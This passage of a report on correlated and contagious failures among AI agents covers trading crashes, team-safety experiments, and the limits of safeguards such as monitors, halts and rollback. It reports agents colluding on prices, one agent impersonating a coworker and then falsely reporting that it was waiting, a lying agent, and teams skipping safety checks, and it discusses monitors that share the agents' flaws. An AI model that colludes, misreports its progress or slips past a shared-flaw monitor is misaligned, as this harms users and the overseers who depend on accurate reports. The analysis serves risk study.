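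In other experiments, AI traders didn't reliably produce the large price bubbles seen among human traders (*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, 2025) and copied one another less than finance professionals did (Hansen and Lee). The second result is evidence against contagion through copying, but agents that ignore each other can still sell at the same time if they interpret the same headline in the same way.

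### How much trading do AI agents do?

Kohli notes that data on AI agents' orders don't yet exist at scale, and assumes that their share of the market is between 1% and 15%. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. In a simulated market five times as deep as the one above, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash. That is about 1% of those accounts, but the agents would all have to hold the same stock and react in the same way.

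Professional firms appear to be more cautious. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses of AI in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). But the FSB describes the early adopters as users of traditional machine learning, so a high figure for "AI trading" would be weak evidence of how widely language-model agents are used.

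Regulators have nevertheless warned about correlated behaviour. In October 2025 the FSB said that heavy reliance on the same models and hardware could lead to herd-like behaviour, according to Sharecafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks*. It repeated the concern about shared models and data in June 2026, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Breeden warned that agents reacting the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility, and raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch.

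The ECB, the euro area's central bank, describes how agents could behave alike without sharing a language model. It studied simpler programs that learn by trial and error whether to leave their money in an investment fund. Each default they experienced made staying look worse, so they came to withdraw too often. Separate programs can learn the same excessive caution from similar losses, and those losses would be a common cause of withdrawals even if the programs never reacted to one another.

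These warnings rest mainly on theory and simulation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, recommends treating simulated markets as a source of hypotheses. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are now observing language models that manage portfolios in an artificial market.

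Kohli's results suggest that regulators should collect data on what agents trade as well as which models they use. Across 240 simulated economies, the concentration of providers did not help predict later extreme falls. An index based on agents' total orders, market volatility and the effect of orders on prices explained 56% of the variation in these falls across economies that Kohli had not used to fit the forecast. The index would need recalibrating for a real market, and no single firm could compute it, because each sees only its own clients' orders.

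## Which safeguards work against which kind of failure?

Few safeguards work well against both common-cause failure and contagion, and some make one of them rarer and the other more likely.

| Safeguard | Against a shared flaw | Against contagion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Helps if the new model lacks the flaw | Helps if the new model rejects what the old one passes on | Weaker models make more mistakes |
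| Agents that check other agents | Helps if the checker makes different mistakes | Can stop a failure or pass it on | More computing and an extra link |
| Segmentation | No effect | Limits the spread from one seed | Groups can't help each other |
| Structured handoffs | Little effect | Lower the adoption probability | A mistake in the format or document reaches everyone |
| Checks against outside facts | Catch factual errors | Lower the adoption probability | Time, and dependence on the source |
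| Rollback | Undoes reversible harm but may replay the flaw | Works if the operator also removes every copy | Lost work and repeated actions |
| Staged updates | Confine a new flaw to the first group | Help only if that group is closed off | Slower repairs |
| Automatic halts | Help only if the harm takes time | Work if they are faster than the spread | Interrupted work |

### Different models, and the trouble with everyone's best choice

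Copies of one model can behave more alike than their operators expect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared job queue that had limited capacity. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because their contexts will differ.

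A second model can break this uniformity, though models from different companies share many mistakes too. Another difficulty, seen in banking, is that the safest choice for each firm can be dangerous for all of them together. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that a bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over more assets, but that systemic crises become more likely when banks do this.

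Suppose two unrelated assets each pay between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and a bank fails if it receives less than 10. If each of two banks holds a different asset, each fails 10% of the time and both fail 1% of the time. If each bank instead puts half its money in each asset, it fails only when the average payment is below 10, which happens 2% of the time. But the banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together, and the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2%. For example, if one asset pays 2 and the other 15, both banks receive 8.5 and fail, whereas a bank that held only the second asset would have survived.

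*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) studies the choice this leaves to a regulator who cares most about avoiding many failures at once. *Contagion and Stability in Financial Networks* (2016) measures the cost of a crisis as Kˢ, where K is the number of banks that fail and s is at least 1. In the example, specialised banks are better for society than identical ones only if losing both banks costs more than 18 times as much as losing one, which requires s to be above about 4.2.

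The banks could also diversify differently, with each holding its own pair of four such assets. Each would then fail 2% of the time, and both would fail only 0.04% of the time. Real banks seem to have moved towards the riskier arrangement. *Systemic risk in dynamical networks with stochastic failure criterion* (2014) used 64,289 balance sheets of US commercial banks from 1976 to 2008. Its diversification index averaged 0.51 for the banks' lending, compared with 0.33 for loans allocated at random, and in the study's model the higher diversification made the system riskier.

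The closest parallel among AI users is a majority vote of several models. Suppose there are three firms and three models, and each model fails on 10% of tasks, independently of the others. If each firm uses a different model, all three firms fail together on 0.1% of tasks. If every firm takes a majority vote of all three models, each firm's failure rate drops to 2.8%, but the firms all fail on the same tasks, so joint failure is 28 times as common.

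Firms that all pick the same best model face a similar problem, although their safety comes from the model's quality rather than from mixing. If three firms use a model that fails on 5% of tasks, all three fail together on 5%. If two of them instead used two other models that each fail on 10%, all three would fail together on only 0.05%, assuming independent errors. The real difference is smaller because models' errors are correlated.

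How much it matters that firms use the same model depends on what the firms do. If three companies' invoice agents misread the same date, the harm is about three times what it would be at one company. If three neighbouring hospitals lose their triage agents on the same night, they also can't send patients to each other. A regulator therefore has a good reason to ask the hospitals to use different models, and a much weaker reason to ask the companies to do so.

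### Teams that check their own work

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a group of agents can act against the values their developer trained into each of them (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then tested which ways of organising a team prevent this (*Aligning AI Teams*).

In Srinivasan and colleagues' main test, a project manager divided a programming job among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget would pay for only 14 treatments. Each team therefore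 had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers compared its choice with that of a single agent on the same model.

A second task was to recommend 50 news articles when the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, averaged over five Claude models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Recommendations free of misinformation (percentage points) |
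|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Only the two together helped reliably, and for one model on the news task they closed only part of the gap.

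The group chat's effect varied widely around its average. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 54 percentage points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6. Mutual review did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were other coders, dedicated agents or the manager, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't help either.

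Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. On the sepsis task, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the safety lead's, but only 6% of the document's. The document seems instead to have made each coder more cautious. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage. These percentages are weaker evidence than the gains, because the researchers assigned the arrangements but only observed the behaviours.

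This is closer to a common-cause failure than to contagion. Every coder had the same habit of staying within its assignment, so the failure didn't need to spread from one coder to another. A safety lead gives one agent both a view of the whole and the authority to act on it. But the lead runs on the same model as the coders, so it can restore the judgement a single agent would have but doesn't correct flaws in that judgement.

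A company can't predict from one task how its team of agents will do on another. With Mythos Preview, the basic team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 points lower than a single agent's, the largest gap among the five models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

### A reviewer is also a link

Suppose 20 agents never communicate, and a company adds one reviewer that reads all their reports and sends back comments. If one agent's report contains a harmful instruction, the reviewer has a 30% chance of adopting it, and each of the other 19 agents then has a 20% chance of adopting it from the reviewer's comments. The report would cause an average of 0.3 × 19 × 0.2 = 1.14 further failures among the agents, compared with none if there were no reviewer.

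The company can avoid most of this by starting the reviewer with an empty context for each report and letting it answer only "accept" or "reject". But the reviewer can then no longer explain what is wrong or detect the same mistake in several reports.

Making agents more sceptical creates a similar conflict. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% with Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with Mythos 5. In another test, four agents discussed a decision. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

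An agent does better on the first test if it distrusts a colleague, and better on the second if it listens to a lone dissenter. Making the agent more or less trusting in general would improve one result and worsen the other, so it needs some way to check the particular claim.

### Handoffs and outside facts

In a structured handoff, an agent passes on work in a fixed form that states the goal, limits, evidence and remaining work. The recipient can then reject an incomplete message, as agents did in experiments by Zhou and colleagues before fetching a fresh copy of the evidence. The safety document in the sepsis test is a related idea, but every coder reads it, so a wrong sentence in it is a common cause of error for all of them. Such a sentence does more damage when agents follow a shared specification more closely.

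Checking outside facts helps against both kinds of failure, because a false belief conflicts with the facts whether an agent invented it or copied it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Its screen had shown evidence of the mistake, and checking the staff directory could have ended the wait.

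Wang and colleagues judged that three controls could have prevented most of the 95 failed runs they studied: independent judges that read the neglected evidence, task terms fixed before work begins, and repeated checks of beliefs against the environment. Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so they could prevent far fewer failures in practice. The checks also take time, and if every agent consults the same database, an error in it will mislead them all.

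### What closed groups can and can't contain

Segmentation divides the damage from a single seed failure by the number of groups, if agents keep as many links inside their own group as they had before. The benefit shrinks as the number of seeds grows. The table shows the average share of agents affected when the branching ratio is 2 and the seeds are placed at random.

| Seed failures | One population | Ten closed groups |
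|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 80% | 45% |
| 50 | 80% | 79% |

A flaw in the shared model needs no path between groups at all, since it is already in every one.

The groups must also be closed to every kind of influence from one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that if a company separates the groups' networks but lets agents write to anyone, the number of groups stops mattering once messages alone can sustain an outbreak. If messages have a branching ratio of 1.2, an outbreak can reach at least 31% of all agents, whether there are two groups or 200.

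Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices in a simulated market. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. A shared tendency in the model probably contributed too, and separating the agents wouldn't remove it.

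Separating agents gives up whatever they would gain from working together. In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security weaknesses in software, while agents working independently found 21. This overstates the forum's benefit, because the connected agents used about four times as much computing and found roughly half of their weaknesses in code that the independent agents weren't told to search. In the code that both groups searched, the two methods cost about the same per weakness. Both groups found only 12 of the same weaknesses, so a company might do best to run some agents with a forum and others independently.

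### Rollback, staged updates and halts

Rollback returns an agent to a saved state from before the error. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Other agents may also pass the error back to the restored agent.

A restored agent can also repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software gives each payment request a key so that the recipient can ignore a duplicate, but an agent writes a new request each time, and the new wording may not match the old key. Restoring the agent also doesn't change anything outside it, so the colleague's name would still be on the wrong account.

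Staged updates, also called canary releases, give a new version to a few agents first. Nagaraj and Lee recommend this because it reduces the share of agents exposed to a bad update. How well it works depends on how soon the flaw appears. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents test an update for a week. If something triggers the flaw on 20% of days, the company has a 79% chance of seeing it before the other agents get the update. If the trigger occurs on 1% of days, the chance is only 7%. Adding test agents won't help if the same trigger affects all of them on the same day.

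Releasing updates in stages can conflict with the response to an outbreak. A fix for a harmful message that is already spreading should reach every agent quickly, but the fix is also an update and could give them all the same flaw. If agents in the test group can write to the others, a failure in the test group can also spread to agents that never received the update.

Automatic halts give people time to respond to a contagion. If one agent fails and each failure causes two more ten minutes later, a halt at 30 minutes leaves 15 agents affected, while a halt at an hour leaves 127. Neither halt helps if a shared flaw makes every agent fail at once.

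What happens after a halt matters as much as how quickly the halt comes. In the trading simulations, freezing new orders helped, while automatic selling deepened the crash. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

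Financial regulators require investment firms to have order limits and emergency halts. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticises this approach as reductionist because it assumes that a disorderly market can be traced to a fault in one firm. If many firms halt at the same signal, they could leave a market without buyers even though each firm has followed the rules.

### Can monitoring reduce the harm from a shared flaw?

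Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't lower the floor on irreversible harm, but they assume that monitoring acts only after the harm occurs. In their example, a shock occurs on 3% of days, and each exposed agent then has a 50% chance of doing irreversible harm of size 1. If every agent is exposed, the average harm over the worst 5% of days is 0.304. By their formula, halving either the share of agents exposed or the chance of harm that exposure adds lowers this average to 0.157. Halving both lowers it to 0.084, while better review leaves it at 0.304.

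Under the paper's definitions, a monitor that reads a proposed action and can block it counts as prevention, even if it runs the same software as one that reviews actions afterwards. In the paper's hospital example, requiring a clinician's approval lowers the floor, while auditing past decisions faster does not. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt a monitor that acts in time.

Nagaraj and Lee extend the argument to guardrails that operate while agents are running, and find that the chance of an irreversible event is the same under every such policy. This also assumes that guardrails don't affect how often agents commit to an irreversible action. Whether that is realistic depends on the action. For example, an operator can hold a bank transfer for an hour but can't hold a message that another agent has already read.

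The monitor may have the same flaw as the agents. Suppose it blocks 90% of harmful actions in testing. If it also blocks 90% on the day of the shock, the floor falls from 0.304 to about 0.039. If it runs on the same model as the agents, the shock may also stop it from recognising harmful actions, and the floor could stay at 0.304. Ordinary tests would give the same 90% in both cases, so an operator has to test the monitor on the mistakes the agents share, or remove the agents' dangerous permission and have people do that part of the work.

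### When the agents belong to different organisations

Most of these safeguards depend on one operator being able to change every agent. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents and can use any safeguard in the table. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. The rules could require a standard form for handoffs or a common way to halt trading, but no member can roll back another member's agents, and members may have reasons not to report their own failures. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no central authority. An organisation can restrict what its own agents read and do, but it needs public infrastructure or collective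 action to limit a failure that spreads among everyone else's agents.

A common cause can affect separate organisations even if they have no contact with each other. For example, two competitors may use the same model and never learn that they do. The model's provider is then better placed than either of them to find a flaw in it, release an update in stages and warn both.

Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that the liability rules now being drafted assume a single agent, even though agents often delegate parts of a request to agents that other companies built. If a travel company's agent accepts a false price from an airline's agent and passes it to a bank's agent, all three companies had a chance to stop the error, and each can blame the others.

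Organisations may do too little even when they know what to do. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms linked by contagion underinvest in prevention, and the shortfall grows the further a firm's failure would spread. Suppose removing a dangerous permission costs a firm 10, saves it 6 in expected losses and saves its partners 8. The change is worth 14 in total, but the firm won't pay for it alone. Its partners could contribute, or make the change a condition of connecting to their agents, but in an open environment the firm may not know who its partners are.
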